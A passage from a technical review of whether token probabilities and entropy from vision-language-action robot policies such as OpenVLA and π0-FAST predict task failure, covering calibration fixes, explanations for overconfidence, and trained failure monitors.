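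Huang and colleagues also tested the prompt ensemble and adjusted its output to fit recorded successes and failures. Halfway through the trials, the adjusted ensemble had a very low ECE of 0.028, but its Brier score of 0.165 was almost the same as the constant forecast's 0.167. They explain that the adjusted values were close to the overall success rate and hardly separated successes from failures. Each estimate took 713 milliseconds, compared with 65 for the plain token probabilities.

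### Platt scaling

The second repair fits a correction to labelled trials. Platt scaling passes the original confidence z, or its logit, through an S-shaped curve:

$$c' = \sigma(az + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The developer chooses a and b to make the recorded successes and failures as probable as possible. If confidence is unrelated to success, the best fit has a close to 0. For OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, b would then be ln(0.532/0.468), or about 0.13, and every trial would receive a confidence of 0.53. Platt scaling can therefore produce excellent calibration from a score that doesn't help predict success. If a is positive, Platt scaling doesn't change the ranking of trials, so ROC-AUC stays the same.

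Zollo and Zemel found that ECE differed by up to a factor of two between action dimensions, with no dimension consistently best or worst. They therefore proposed action-wise Platt scaling, which fits a separate curve to each of the seven dimensions before averaging:

$$c' = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{d=1}^{7} \sigma(a_d z_d + b_d)$$

They tested it with MolmoAct and the three versions of OpenVLA on Spatial and Goal. For each of 1,000 random splits, they fitted the curves to 20% of the trials and measured ECE on the rest. It consistently had a lower ECE than ordinary Platt scaling, by almost 20% in some cases. It also beat other standard corrections, including histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the success rate of its bin.

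Action-wise scaling can change how trials rank by confidence, because it can fit a steeper curve to an action dimension whose confidence is related to success than to one whose confidence isn't. It might therefore also improve failure detection, but Zollo and Zemel report its gains only as reductions in expected calibration error (ECE).

Godwin (2026), in *CalVLA*, instead retrained OpenVLA to assign higher token probabilities in successful rollouts than in failed rollouts of the same task. On LIBERO-10, ROC-AUC for the least confident action dimension rose from 44.9% to 73.3%. The robot's success rate on the 100 test trials fell from 58% to an average of 55% across three training runs. Godwin measured only how well confidence ranked the rollouts, so it is unclear whether calibration also improved.

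### How far the signal can be trusted

Zollo and Zemel argue that token probabilities contain useful information about success. They cite low expected calibration error (ECE) in several settings, a wider gap between successes and failures midway through a task, and gains from two lightweight repairs. The change in the gap over time is the strongest evidence, because confidence scores can have low ECE without distinguishing failures from successes. Zollo and Zemel also caution that low ECE in one setting does not guarantee low ECE in another.

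They ran all their experiments in simulation, on LIBERO, with models fine-tuned for its tasks. They explain that measuring calibration on real robots would take thousands of trials. Their results therefore don't show how well confidence matches the chance of success on unfamiliar tasks, or with sensor noise and worn hardware.

Huang and colleagues tested unfamiliar conditions with LIBERO-Pro and LIBERO-Plus, which change features such as the objects, their positions, the lighting and the camera angle. After they recalibrated the prompt ensemble on labelled rollouts from each benchmark, its average Brier scores were 0.165 on LIBERO-Pro and 0.175 on LIBERO-Plus. Always predicting the success rate for each type of change would have scored 0.167 and 0.173, so the ensemble was about as informative as the success rate alone.

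*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* includes experiments on two real robots. The table gives Brier scores on unseen tasks, with p(1 − p) for comparison. The last column shows scores for a predictor trained on token probabilities and labelled outcomes.

| Policy and setting | Success rate | Constant forecast | Average NLL | Average entropy | Trained predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
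| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 52% | 0.250 | 0.364 | 0.313 | 0.197 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 60.2% | 0.240 | 0.218 | 0.222 | 0.141 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO-10 | 90.6% | 0.085 | 0.532 | 0.391 | 0.107 |
| OpenVLA, real WidowX arm | 45.8% | 0.248 | 0.282 | 0.426 | 0.192 |
| π0-FAST, real Franka arm | 50% | 0.250 | 0.294 | 0.281 | 0.228 |

This UniVLA is a different model from the UniVLA in Zollo and Zemel's study. The Brier scores for NLL and entropy also depend on how the researchers converted these two measures into probabilities.

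On both real arms, the plain scores did worse than the constant forecast, with ROC-AUCs of 44 to 53%. They beat the constant forecast only for π0-FAST in simulation. The trained predictor beat the constant forecast in every setting except UniVLA, where failures were rare. Its ROC-AUC was 73% on the WidowX arm but only 57% on the Franka arm.

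## Why a model can be confident in an action that fails

A token score can warn of a failure only if the policy's probabilities change when an attempt goes wrong. Researchers have proposed several reasons why the probabilities may not change, or may change just as much in successful attempts. Experiments support some of these explanations, though mostly for policies that don't generate tokens, and the rest are still conjecture.

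### Predicting the demonstrator's next token

OpenVLA's training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies of the demonstrators' choices. Suppose that in one situation, 90% of the demonstrators' movements fall into bin 140 and 10% into bin 141. A perfectly trained model gives the two bins probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so the entropy of its prediction is 0.325 nats. This entropy measures how much the demonstrators' movements varied, not whether the robot will complete the task.

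Zollo and Zemel point out that after an irreversible mistake, an estimate of the chance of success should fall towards zero, but the policy may still give its next movement a high probability. For example, demonstrators nearly always lift the gripper after closing it around a bowl. If the robot misses the bowl but the camera image looks much the same, the policy may still give lifting a high probability. OpenVLA receives only the current image, so it can't detect the mistake by comparing that image with earlier ones.

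Robots sometimes carry on with a task after a failed grasp. *SAFE* describes OpenVLA missing a grasp and going on to the placing movement. In *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), which studies how policies recover from mistakes, a robot failed to grasp a black bowl and then carried its empty gripper along the usual path to the plate. In another of its examples, the robot was told to open the top drawer of a cabinet but made a placing movement near a plate. These examples don't show how much probability the policies assigned to their movements.

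If this explanation is right, token scores should be least useful late in failed attempts. Zollo and Zemel found that the gap in confidence between successful and failed trials closed towards the end, which is consistent with this. However, they averaged over all failed trials, without separating those in which the robot had made an irreversible mistake from those in which it only ran out of time. The models' training objective does not match the task's outcome, but it is unknown how many of the missed failures this mismatch causes.

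### Several good ways to act

High entropy can also be harmless. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* gives examples of tasks with several valid solutions, such as when a robot can pick up any of three objects first, grasp an object from the side or from above, or pass an obstacle on either side. If half the demonstrators passed a bottle on the left and half on the right, a well-trained model should give each side a probability of 0.5. The entropy is then 0.693 nats, although both movements are safe.

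In OpenVLA, uncertainty between two equally likely directions may appear in only one of the seven action tokens. Once the model has generated a token that moves the hand left, the other six may have entropy near zero. The largest token entropy is then 0.693 nats, but the average is only 0.099.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the data, and collecting more demonstrations doesn't remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and relevant demonstrations reduce it. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße et al., 2026) describes a robot policy's epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about which actions the demonstrations imply in a given situation. It is large where many models would fit the training data equally well but predict different actions.

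*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* gives the standard formula for separating the two. Let a be the movement, x the observation and θ the parameters of one model that fits the training data:

$$\operatorname{Var}(a \mid x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\operatorname{Var}(a \mid x,\theta)\right]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_\theta\left(\mathbb{E}[a \mid x,\theta]\right)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

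The aleatoric part is the average spread within each model, and the epistemic part is the disagreement between the models' average movements. Suppose that passing the bottle on the left is −1 and passing it on the right is +1, and that two models fit the demonstrations equally well:

| Situation | Model A | Model B | Entropy of either model | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
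| Familiar, both sides demonstrated | 50% left, 50% right | 50% left, 50% right | 0.693 | 1 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar | 100% left | 100% right | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A developer with only one of these models would get a warning in the familiar situation and none in the unfamiliar one. In practice, a model may also spread its probability evenly because it has learned too little to favour either side. An entropy of 0.693 can therefore reflect varied demonstrations, missing knowledge or both, and the developer can't tell which from a single softmax.

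Keller and colleagues argue that a single model's entropy or confidence cannot represent epistemic uncertainty. They add that either measure may still correlate with how well the training data cover a situation, for example because estimates of aleatoric uncertainty become unreliable far from those data.

*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty* tests the distinction with π0.5, which generates continuous movements. One method sampled five movements from the unchanged model, which should mainly reveal aleatoric uncertainty. The other took one movement from each of five versions of the model, the original and four with small random changes to its weights, which should reveal epistemic uncertainty. In both cases, the failure score was the variance of the five movements. The table gives ROC-AUC on three suites in which the researchers had moved the objects from their usual positions:

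| Suite | Five samples from one model | Five versions of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 94.3% | 96.1% |
| Object | 48.4% | 64.0% |
| Goal | 84.8% | 89.1% |

Changing the weights worked better than sampling from one model on all three suites, as the theory predicts. But sampling did nearly as well on Spatial, where it should have been of little use if it measured only harmless variation. The spread of a single model's movements evidently rose in many failing attempts too. The experiment didn't include token entropy, so it is unclear how far this finding applies to it.

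Having several good options is also harmless only if the robot commits to one. *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* (Yi, Dasgupta et al., 2026) studies a policy that predicts all the tokens of a chunk at once, each independently of the others. Such a policy can combine the start of a path to the left with the end of a path to the right. The policy succeeded in 27.1% of attempts on RoboCasa, a simulated benchmark of kitchen tasks, compared with 42.8% for a version that generated the time steps in sequence. OpenVLA and π0-FAST also generate their tokens in sequence, which should limit such clashes within a decision.

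Yi and colleagues then applied classifier-free guidance, which concentrates the probabilities by amplifying the difference between predictions made with and without the robot's observations. The success rate of the policy with independent tokens rose to 49.2%. Yet guidance almost never reduced the error in the predicted hand position by more than 1 mm, and Yi and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to fewer clashes between tokens. A policy's probabilities can therefore become much more concentrated without its predictions becoming much more accurate.

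### Distance between bins

Neither entropy nor NLL takes account of the distance between bins. Developers commonly rescale each dimension to a range from −1 to 1 before binning, according to *Ordered Action Tokens for Visuomotor Policy Learning* (2026). With 256 bins, neighbouring commands then differ by 2/256, or about 0.008. The table compares three ways in which a model might divide its probability:

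| Probability | Entropy (nats) | Distance between outermost commands | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half on each of two neighbouring bins | 0.693 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| Equal shares on eight neighbouring bins | 2.079 | 0.055 | 0.018 |
| Half on each of the two end bins | 0.693 | 1.992 | 0.996 |

If the full range corresponds to 4 cm of movement, the commands in the eight neighbouring bins differ by at most about 1 mm, while those in the two end bins differ by almost 4 cm. Entropy is three times as high for the eight bins, although the choice between the end bins is far more likely to determine whether the hand hits something.

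The training loss also ignores distance. A model that puts nearly all of its probability in the bin next to the correct one would incur the same loss if it put that probability at the far end of the range. *E0* (2025), which proposes a policy with discrete actions, argues that ignoring distance makes robots more precise. A loss based on distance penalises near misses only lightly, which can lead a model to smooth over small but important differences between movements.

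Even so, models can learn which bins are close together. *MolmoAct* (2025) encourages this by assigning neighbouring bins to neighbouring symbols in the language model's vocabulary, which tend to share characters. Earlier models used unrelated tokens. Yi and colleagues looked for learned order in two policies with 512 bins per dimension by comparing the vectors that the output layer uses to compute each bin's logit. For 88% of the bins in one policy and 100% in the other, the most similar vector belonged to a direct neighbour. The similarity fell to chance level for bins about 45 apart.

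The policy with the 88% figure is of a type that Yi and colleagues normally train with a modified loss, which also rewards probability on nearby bins. This loss could have taught the policy some of the order of the bins. The standard loss for the other policy has no such term, so ordinary training can probably teach the order too.

Learning the order of the bins may even add to the harmless entropy. When the distance to move is slightly uncertain, a model can spread its probability over several neighbouring bins, as in the table's second row. The entropy formula still ignores how close those bins are to each other.

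*SAFE* reports results that bear on this explanation, although the experiment wasn't designed to test it. For each decision, *SAFE* sampled ten movements from OpenVLA and measured their disagreement in two ways. Variance, which depends on the distance between movements, had a ROC-AUC of 65.4% on unseen tasks. Grouping the movements into clusters and computing the entropy of the clusters gave only 51.4%, about the same as the plain token scores.

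Variance in the gripper command alone had a ROC-AUC of 64.5%, compared with 59.0% for position and 55.3% for rotation, so the benefit may come mostly from giving more weight to disagreement about whether to open or close the gripper. For π0-FAST, cluster entropy did better than variance (80.5% against 74.5%). The token scores are flawed because they ignore distance, but these results suggest that how much this matters depends on the policy.

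### Unfamiliar inputs

A softmax divides a total probability of 1 among the available tokens and reserves none for the possibility that the current scene is unlike anything in the model's training data. In an extreme example, Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier was highly confident about images of random noise.

Part of the problem is that softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 11 and 9 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do logits of 3 and 1. Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025), in *INSIGHT*, a study of when a robot should ask for help, use a measure from research on language models that keeps the information softmax discards. It treats each of the K highest logits, α_k, as an amount of evidence for its token:

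$$\text{epistemic uncertainty} = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} (\alpha_k + 1)}$$

For the two examples above, the result is 0.09 (2/22) with the larger logits and 0.33 (2/6) with the smaller ones. A model with weak evidence for every token would therefore appear uncertain even if softmax gave one token a high probability.

Larger logits don't necessarily represent more evidence. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the training loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't directly determine the logits' overall level. Karli and colleagues gave a classifier this measure of evidence together with entropy and NLL, so the classifier's accuracy doesn't show how much the measure contributed.

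Most of the evidence that robots are overconfident concerns their behaviour. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty* cites studies in which VLAs in changed conditions ignored their instructions and repeated movement patterns they had apparently memorised. A robot that does this looks confident, but its token probabilities could still be low. Huang and colleagues found that confidence on LIBERO-Pro and LIBERO-Plus was about as informative as the average success rate, but this doesn't show whether confidence stayed high in failed attempts or fell equally in failed and successful ones.

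A direct test would record the token probabilities of a token-based VLA in familiar and altered scenes and compare the failures in each. If softmax overconfidence explains the missed failures, the model should be about as confident when it fails in altered scenes as when it succeeds in familiar ones. Overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs is well established for classifiers, but until someone runs such a test, it is only a plausible explanation for missed robot failures.

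Lower confidence in every unfamiliar scene would not solve the problem either, since unfamiliarity doesn't imply failure, as Keller and colleagues stress.

### Freezing and repeated grasps

OpenVLA chooses the most likely action tokens given the current image and the instruction. If these tokens keep the robot almost still, the next image will be almost the same, and so will the probabilities. The robot can then remain stuck while the entropy hardly changes. If that entropy is low, a monitor that uses only the current decision may never raise an alarm.

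OpenVLA usually failed by freezing or shaking in *SAFE*'s LIBERO rollouts. *SAFE* doesn't report the entropy at those moments, so the idea that OpenVLA is confident when it freezes remains a hypothesis. OpenVLA's failures in the SimplerEnv study had low entropy, which is consistent with this hypothesis, but that study didn't compare freezing with other failures.

A robot could also freeze because its policy is undecided. If staying still has a probability of 0.4, moving left 0.3 and moving right 0.3, greedy decoding keeps the robot still even though the entropy is high, at 1.09 nats. If left and right are nearly tied for most likely, a tiny change in the image can reverse the choice, and the hand may shake. *SAFE* describes freezing and shaking together, but the two could have quite different entropies. Researchers could check by marking the steps at which the arm hardly moves and comparing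 their entropy with that of successful attempts at the same stage, including normal pauses.

*Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) compared several policies on a real robot arm and found that repetition loops and unstable grasps were common in all of them. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), which describes the winning entry in the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a robot-learning competition, suggests one reason a robot can get stuck after a missed grasp. One of the entry's most common failures was closing the gripper on empty air. The training data contained almost no examples of a robot reopening its gripper after closing it, so the robot often couldn't continue.

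The team added a rule that made the robot fully open its gripper if it was closed at a stage of the task where it had never been closed in the training data. This roughly doubled the success rate on selected tasks where missed grasps were common. The rule didn't use the policy's confidence. The result supports the idea that a robot stays stuck because its training data lacks examples of recovery, but it doesn't show whether the policy was confident while stuck.

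### Tokens that mix joints and moments

A low-probability token in π0-FAST has no fixed physical meaning, because FAST combines information from different joints and time steps. For a similar reason, Zollo and Zemel couldn't calculate a separate confidence for each action dimension of NORA, which also compresses its action chunks.

With the standard version of the cosine transform and a chunk of 50 time steps, raising the rounded strength of the slowest wave by one shifts a joint by about 0.014 at every step, on a scale from −1 to 1. The same change to the fastest wave adds a slight tremor that averages out to zero. A low probability could reflect doubt about either wave's strength. FAST tokens also vary in how many rounded strengths they encode, so choosing another token can change which waves the following tokens describe.

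This makes it hard to give more weight to the parts of a movement that matter most, such as closing the gripper. But in *SAFE*'s simulated tests on unseen tasks, the token scores worked better for π0-FAST than for OpenVLA, the opposite of what we would expect if mixed tokens were the main reason for weak results. The two policies differ in other ways, including how they fail, so the comparison doesn't rule that out, but it suggests that mixed tokens are a smaller problem than some of the others, at least in simulation.

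### When confidence does fall

The argument for token scores relies on the fact that a robot's decisions affect one another. Zollo and Zemel argue that attempts are more likely to succeed when the policy encounters familiar states and gives its chosen actions high probabilities. A low probability can indicate an ambiguous scene, an unfamiliar state or a problem with perception, any of which makes a later mistake more likely. For example, the policy's confidence fell before the robot knocked over the wine bottle.

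Some failures do involve visible hesitation or instability, as in one *SAFE* example where π0-FAST missed an insertion and its movements then became unstable. Tang and colleagues argue that entropy is most informative when the robot is shaking or hesitating, and that some failures begin with a brief rise in entropy, which an average over the whole attempt can hide. If OpenVLA tends to freeze with high confidence while π0-FAST becomes erratic, that could partly explain why the token scores worked better for π0-FAST in simulation.

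*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* reports results for diffusion and flow-matching policies, each trained on a single task. At each decision, the researchers sampled many possible movements, sorted their positions into bins and calculated the entropy. A second score measured how unfamiliar the robot's observations were. With thresholds set by functional conformal prediction, an alarm that required both scores to be high caught 72% of failures and raised no alarm in 84% of successes. An alarm that required only one high score caught 98% of failures but raised no alarm in only 18% of successes. Most failures therefore involved both unfamiliar observations and uncertain movements, but many successes also involved at least one of the two.

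Karli and colleagues tested token uncertainty more directly, with π0-FAST on a real arm in a toy kitchen. An expert labelled a step as needing help if the robot's next movement would not advance the task. Uncertainty tended to be higher at these steps, which counts against the idea that π0-FAST is usually confident when it makes no progress.

The difference was too small for a simple threshold to be useful. Karli and colleagues set an entropy threshold to miss no more than 20% of the steps labeled as needing help. In familiar conditions, it caught 82% of those steps, but it also flagged nearly two-thirds of the steps at which the robot was doing well. Only 32% of the flagged steps needed help. These figures imply that about 27% of all steps needed help, so a flagged step was only slightly more likely than average to need it.

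## Getting a stronger signal from the model's outputs

The entropy threshold that Karli and colleagues tested poorly predicted when a robot needed help. The same probabilities might predict this better if researchers combined them differently. Some researchers have changed how they pool the scores over time, and some have trained small networks on the token sequences. Others have the policy generate several movements and measure how much they differ.

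### Sliding windows

Tang and colleagues start with e_t, OpenVLA's average token entropy at each step. Averaging e_t over a whole rollout can hide a short period of uncertainty. Suppose a 300-step rollout has an entropy of 0.5, except during 60 steps of hesitation, when it is 1.5. Its average is 0.7, the same as for a rollout that stays at 0.7 throughout.

Tang and colleagues instead average e_t over every run of w consecutive steps and take the highest of these averages:

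$$S = \max_t \; \frac{1}{w}\sum_{k=t}^{t+w-1} e_k$$

With a window of 60 steps, the hesitant attempt scores 1.5 and the steady one 0.7. A single step with an entropy of 4 matters much less, because if the other 59 steps have an entropy of 0.5, it raises the average only to 0.56.

A plain maximum over time is the same formula with w = 1, so that single step would give a score of 4. According to Tang and colleagues, the maximum did worse than the rollout average because of harmless spikes like this one. The "largest entropy" in *SAFE* is instead a maximum over the tokens of one decision.

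On LIBERO-10, ROC-AUC rose quickly as the window grew from 10 to 50 steps and levelled off between 50 and 90 steps (about 2.5 to 4.5 seconds of movement). But a long window delays the alarm, because the uncertainty has to last long enough to raise the average.

### Weights for shaky movements and for each dimension

Tang and colleagues also give more weight to entropy when the robot's movement is unstable. They look for dimensions in which the command changes sign from one step to the next, for example when the hand moves left and then right. If H_{t,d} is the entropy of the token for dimension d at step t, the weighted entropy is

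$$\tilde H_{t,d} = \begin{cases} \alpha\, H_{t,d} & \text{if the sign changed} \\ (1-\alpha)\, H_{t,d} & \text{if it did not} \end{cases}$$

With α = 0.9, entropy counts nine times as much at a sign change. The full score then replaces the plain average over the seven dimensions with a sum that uses learned weights β_d:

$$S = \max_t \; \frac{1}{w}\sum_{k=t}^{t+w-1}\sum_{d=1}^{7} \beta_d\, \tilde H_{k,d}$$

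They choose w, α and the seven weights with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier settings to pick the next one to try. The search maximises ROC-AUC on half of the labelled rollouts, and they test on the other half. They report that 50 labelled rollouts and less than five minutes on one graphics card are enough.

| ROC-AUC (%) | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
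| Rollout average | 84.5 | 54.2 | 64.1 | 46.8 |
| Sign-change weighting only | 84.7 | 56.7 | 67.0 | 50.8 |
| Sliding window only | 90.8 | 76.5 | 83.7 | 69.9 |
| Window and sign-change weighting | 91.9 | 77.2 | 84.1 | 73.8 |
| All three, with learned weights | 93.6 | 79.3 | 81.1 | 83.8 |

The sliding window accounts for most of the improvement on all four suites. On LIBERO-10, where the rollout average was no better than guessing, the window adds 23 points and the learned weights add another 10.

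Sign-change weighting adds at most four points, and the rationale for it is doubtful because on Object and Goal the optimiser chose α = 0.05, which gives *steady* steps 19 times the weight of shaky ones. Tang and colleagues also don't test a simple count of sign changes. OpenVLA often fails by shaking around one position, so the count might predict failure without any token probabilities.

The learned weights are more consistent for the gripper, which received the highest weight the search allowed, ten times the minimum, in all four suites. This agrees with *SAFE*'s finding that, for OpenVLA, disagreement about the gripper was more informative than disagreement about position or rotation.

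A higher ROC-AUC didn't always mean higher accuracy. On Object, the learned weights raised ROC-AUC by two points but cut accuracy from 76.8% to 69.2%, about the accuracy of a monitor that never raises an alarm. On LIBERO-10, they raised accuracy to 74.3%, from 62.2% with the rollout average.

### How much of the gain is real

Tang and colleagues don't mention equalising rollout lengths, and the highest window entropy, unlike a rollout average, tends to increase with length. Suppose successes take 260 steps, failures take 520, and entropy is unrelated to the outcome. A 70-step window can start at 191 points in the success and 451 in the failure, so the highest window would fall in the failure up to 70% of the time. The measured ROC-AUC for the sliding window on LIBERO-10 was 69.9%.

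However, length alone may not explain the gain, because extra length should also help the plain maximum over time, which did worse than the average. Every rollout may contain a few very uncertain steps, in which case extra length would hardly raise the plain maximum. The window may also be detecting long periods of uncertainty after the robot has got stuck, which would be a real sign of failure, though perhaps a late one.

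*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* provides a partial check on Tang and colleagues' result, because it cuts all LIBERO rollouts of a task to the same length before computing ROC-AUC. For OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, the peak of a running average of entropy had a ROC-AUC of 50.5% on seen tasks and 48.1% on unseen ones. This doesn't refute Tang and colleagues' result, because a running average isn't the same as their window and the cut discards late evidence. But nobody has yet shown that pooled entropy beats guessing on LIBERO-10 when rollouts are equally long.

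Tang and colleagues tested for overfitting by applying the settings learned on Spatial to the other suites. ROC-AUC was 78.0% on Object, 81.9% on Goal and 71.5% on LIBERO-10, far above the rollout averages. They conclude that the method learned general principles. However, the version with equal weights for all dimensions scored 77.2%, 84.1% and 73.8% on the same suites. The window evidently transfers, but the weights learned on Spatial helped little or not at all on the other suites.

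The settings learned on Spatial and LIBERO-10 are also similar. Both have α = 0.95, the maximum weight on vertical movement and the gripper, and the minimum weight on all three rotations. Their windows are 93 steps for Spatial and 100 for LIBERO-10. The largest difference is the weight on one horizontal direction, 2.6 for Spatial and 6.9 for LIBERO-10. Yet on LIBERO-10, the Spatial settings give 71.5% and the LIBERO-10 settings give 83.8%.

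This sensitivity to one weight might come from differences between tasks. The search maximises ROC-AUC over all ten tasks together, so it can raise the score by finding a direction in which entropy is higher on hard tasks. Rollouts in the test half come from the same tasks and would show the same pattern. Computing ROC-AUC within each task would show whether this is the cause.

### Learning when to ask for help

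Pooling formulas still reduce each decision to an average. *Ask Before You Act* (2025), a workshop paper by Karli, Kurumisawa and Fitzgerald, used token entropy from π0-FAST to decide when a person should intervene. For the later INSIGHT, Karli and colleagues trained a classifier on the whole sequence of tokens.

For each token, the classifier receives the entropy, the NLL and two measures that treat the largest logits α_k as evidence. One is the epistemic measure described earlier. The other estimates aleatoric uncertainty:

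$$\text{AU} = \sum_k s_k \bigl(\psi(A+1) - \psi(\alpha_k+1)\bigr), \qquad s_k = \alpha_k / A$$

Here A is the sum of the K largest logits, s_k is the kth logit's share of that sum, and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large inputs. When the logits are large, AU is therefore close to the entropy of the shares. For example, logits of 11 and 9 give shares of 0.55 and 0.45, an entropy of 0.688 and an AU of 0.664.

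The classifier is a small transformer, the type of network that language models use, with about 300,000 parameters. It processes the sequence of tokens within one action chunk and outputs the probability that the robot needs help at that step. This version has no memory of earlier steps, although Karli and colleagues stress the value of modelling uncertainty over time.

They fine-tuned π0-FAST on 17 tasks in a toy kitchen and then recorded 160 rollouts of four of them, such as lifting a carrot or putting corn in a pot. Another 469 rollouts used new object positions and unfamiliar objects. They trained the classifier with two kinds of label:

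- **Strong labels:** an expert marked each step at which the robot needed help.
- **Weak labels:** each rollout had only its outcome, success or failure.

Weak labels don't identify the step that went wrong. The weakly trained version therefore computes a raw score ℓ_t for each step and combines them into one score for the rollout:

$$\tilde\ell = \frac{1}{6}\ln \sum_t e^{6\ell_t}$$

This is a soft version of the maximum, so one suspicious step can be enough to predict failure. Doubling a rollout's length by repeating its scores raises the result by only 0.12 (ln 2 / 6), but a longer rollout also has more chances to produce a high ℓ_t.

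The table shows how well each version matched the expert's step labels. The entropy threshold is the one from the previous section.

| Monitor | Needed help and flagged, familiar (%) | Flags that were correct, familiar (%) | Needed help and flagged, changed scenes (%) | Flags that were correct, changed scenes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSIGHT, strong labels | 78.4 | 80.0 | 42.7 | 72.8 |
| INSIGHT, weak labels | 18.5 | 85.3 | 9.6 | 70.5 |
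| Entropy threshold | 81.8 | 32.3 | 74.8 | 45.1 |

In familiar conditions, the strongly trained classifier flagged nearly as many of the steps that needed help as the entropy threshold did, with far fewer false alarms. Its accuracy was 88.7%, compared with about 73% for never requesting help. The weakly trained version flagged so few steps that its accuracy was 76.2%, only slightly better than never requesting help.

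In the changed scenes, the strong version missed more than half of the steps that needed help. The entropy threshold still caught most of them, but because about 43% of all steps in those scenes needed help, its flags were hardly more informative than random ones.

Karli and colleagues also tested how well each monitor predicted the outcome of a whole attempt. In familiar conditions, the weakly trained classifier was right for 81.2% of attempts, the strongly trained one for 75.6%, and an entropy threshold fitted to outcomes for 73.8%. These differences are uncertain because each test group had only 16 attempts and the standard deviations across groups were 11 to 12 points.

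The strongly trained classifier did worse here because a single false alarm makes a successful attempt count as a failure. It triggered help requests at only 4.7% of steps in successful attempts, but that came to 0.71 requests per attempt. In failed attempts, it triggered them at 47% of steps, versus 10.5% for the weakly trained one. A developer who wants a person to step in quickly would prefer the strongly trained version, while one who needs to keep interruptions to a minimum would prefer the weakly trained one.

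A classifier trained on strong labels from the real kitchen also worked on a different π0-FAST model in the LIBERO simulator. Trained on all 629 real rollouts, it predicted LIBERO outcomes with 82.0% accuracy, compared with 93.6% for a version trained on LIBERO outcomes. Both figures may be too high, because failed LIBERO attempts always last longer than successful ones and Karli and colleagues don't mention correcting for this.

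The study compares a network trained on four measures per token with a threshold on a single number, so the classifier's gain could come from the extra measures, the order of the tokens or the training itself. The classifier's input also shows how many tokens the chunk contains, because shorter sequences have padding at the end. If jerky movements take more FAST tokens, the classifier could detect some of them from the token count alone.

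### Predicting success step by step

*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* models how the probabilities change from one decision to the next. Its predictor is a small recurrent network that keeps a memory of the attempt so far and updates its estimate of the chance of success at every step.

Usually, developers train such a network to predict the final outcome from every step. Every step of a failed attempt then has the target "failure", even if the robot was doing well until it dropped a pot near the end. Temporal-difference learning, a standard method for training robots and game-playing programs by reward, instead trains each prediction f_t to match the next one. Only the last prediction has to match the outcome y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

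$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} (f_t - f_{t+1})^2 + (f_T - y)^2$$

In practice, an older copy of the network computes f_{t+1}, so the target doesn't move with every update. Over many rounds of training, information about the outcome spreads backwards from the last step. Early predictions can then reflect what usually happens from similar positions and depend less on how one attempt ended.

The table gives ROC-AUC on unseen tasks, averaged over 21 task splits. "Ordinary training" uses the same kind of network, but the target at every step is the final outcome.

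| Policy and setting | Best plain score (%) | Ordinary training (%) | Temporal-difference training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 55.8 | 72.3 | 72.7 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 63.5 | 82.5 | 83.4 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO-10 | 56.7 | 54.4 | 70.2 |
| OpenVLA, real WidowX arm | 53.2 | 67.1 | 73.0 |
| π0-FAST, real Franka arm | 50.0 | 53.3 | 57.4 |

These tests compared rollouts of equal length within each task, so the predictor can't have scored better just by counting steps. The 17-point improvement over the best plain score for OpenVLA on LIBERO-10 is therefore more convincing than the gains from sliding windows. Most of that improvement comes from training on labelled outcomes, since the two training methods gave nearly the same result. Temporal-difference training made a bigger difference on UniVLA and the WidowX arm.

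*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* gives an example of why outcome labels help. While a robot moves its empty hand through the air, it doesn't matter whether the gripper is open or closed. If the demonstrators opened and closed it at random, the policy will be uncertain about the gripper then, and a plain average will include that uncertainty in the failure signal. A predictor trained on outcome labels can learn to ignore it.

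The trained predictor is specific to the robot and its surroundings. When the researchers applied the one trained on OpenVLA's LIBERO-10 rollouts to the WidowX arm, its ROC-AUC fell to 53.7%, although the policy was again a version of OpenVLA.

The researchers also used the predictor to choose OpenVLA's movements. At each step, they sampled ten candidates, simulated the result of each and picked the one with the highest predicted chance of success. On three unseen tasks, the success rate rose by 13 percentage points to 55%. A real robot has no such simulator, but the experiment shows that the predictions were good enough to improve the robot's behaviour.

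### Disagreement between sampled movements

A policy can also reveal uncertainty by generating different movements for the same image and instruction. *SAFE*'s variance score sums the variance of ten sampled movements over all dimensions. Its cluster entropy depends only on how the ten movements divide into clusters. This score is adapted from a method for language models that groups answers with the same meaning. It is zero if all ten movements are in one cluster, and 0.693 if five go left of a bottle and five go right.

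STAC, which Agia and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares plans made at different times. A policy that outputs chunks of actions often replans before it has carried out the whole chunk, so the old and new chunks overlap. STAC samples several chunks each time and measures how much the two sets differ over the shared steps. The original version used 256 samples, and *SAFE* used ten. STAC-Single, a faster version from *SAFE*, compares one old chunk with one new one. OpenVLA outputs one movement at a time, so neither version applies to it.

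The table gives *SAFE*'s ROC-AUC on unseen tasks, with largest NLL for comparison. The LIBERO-10 results use rollouts of equal length within each task.

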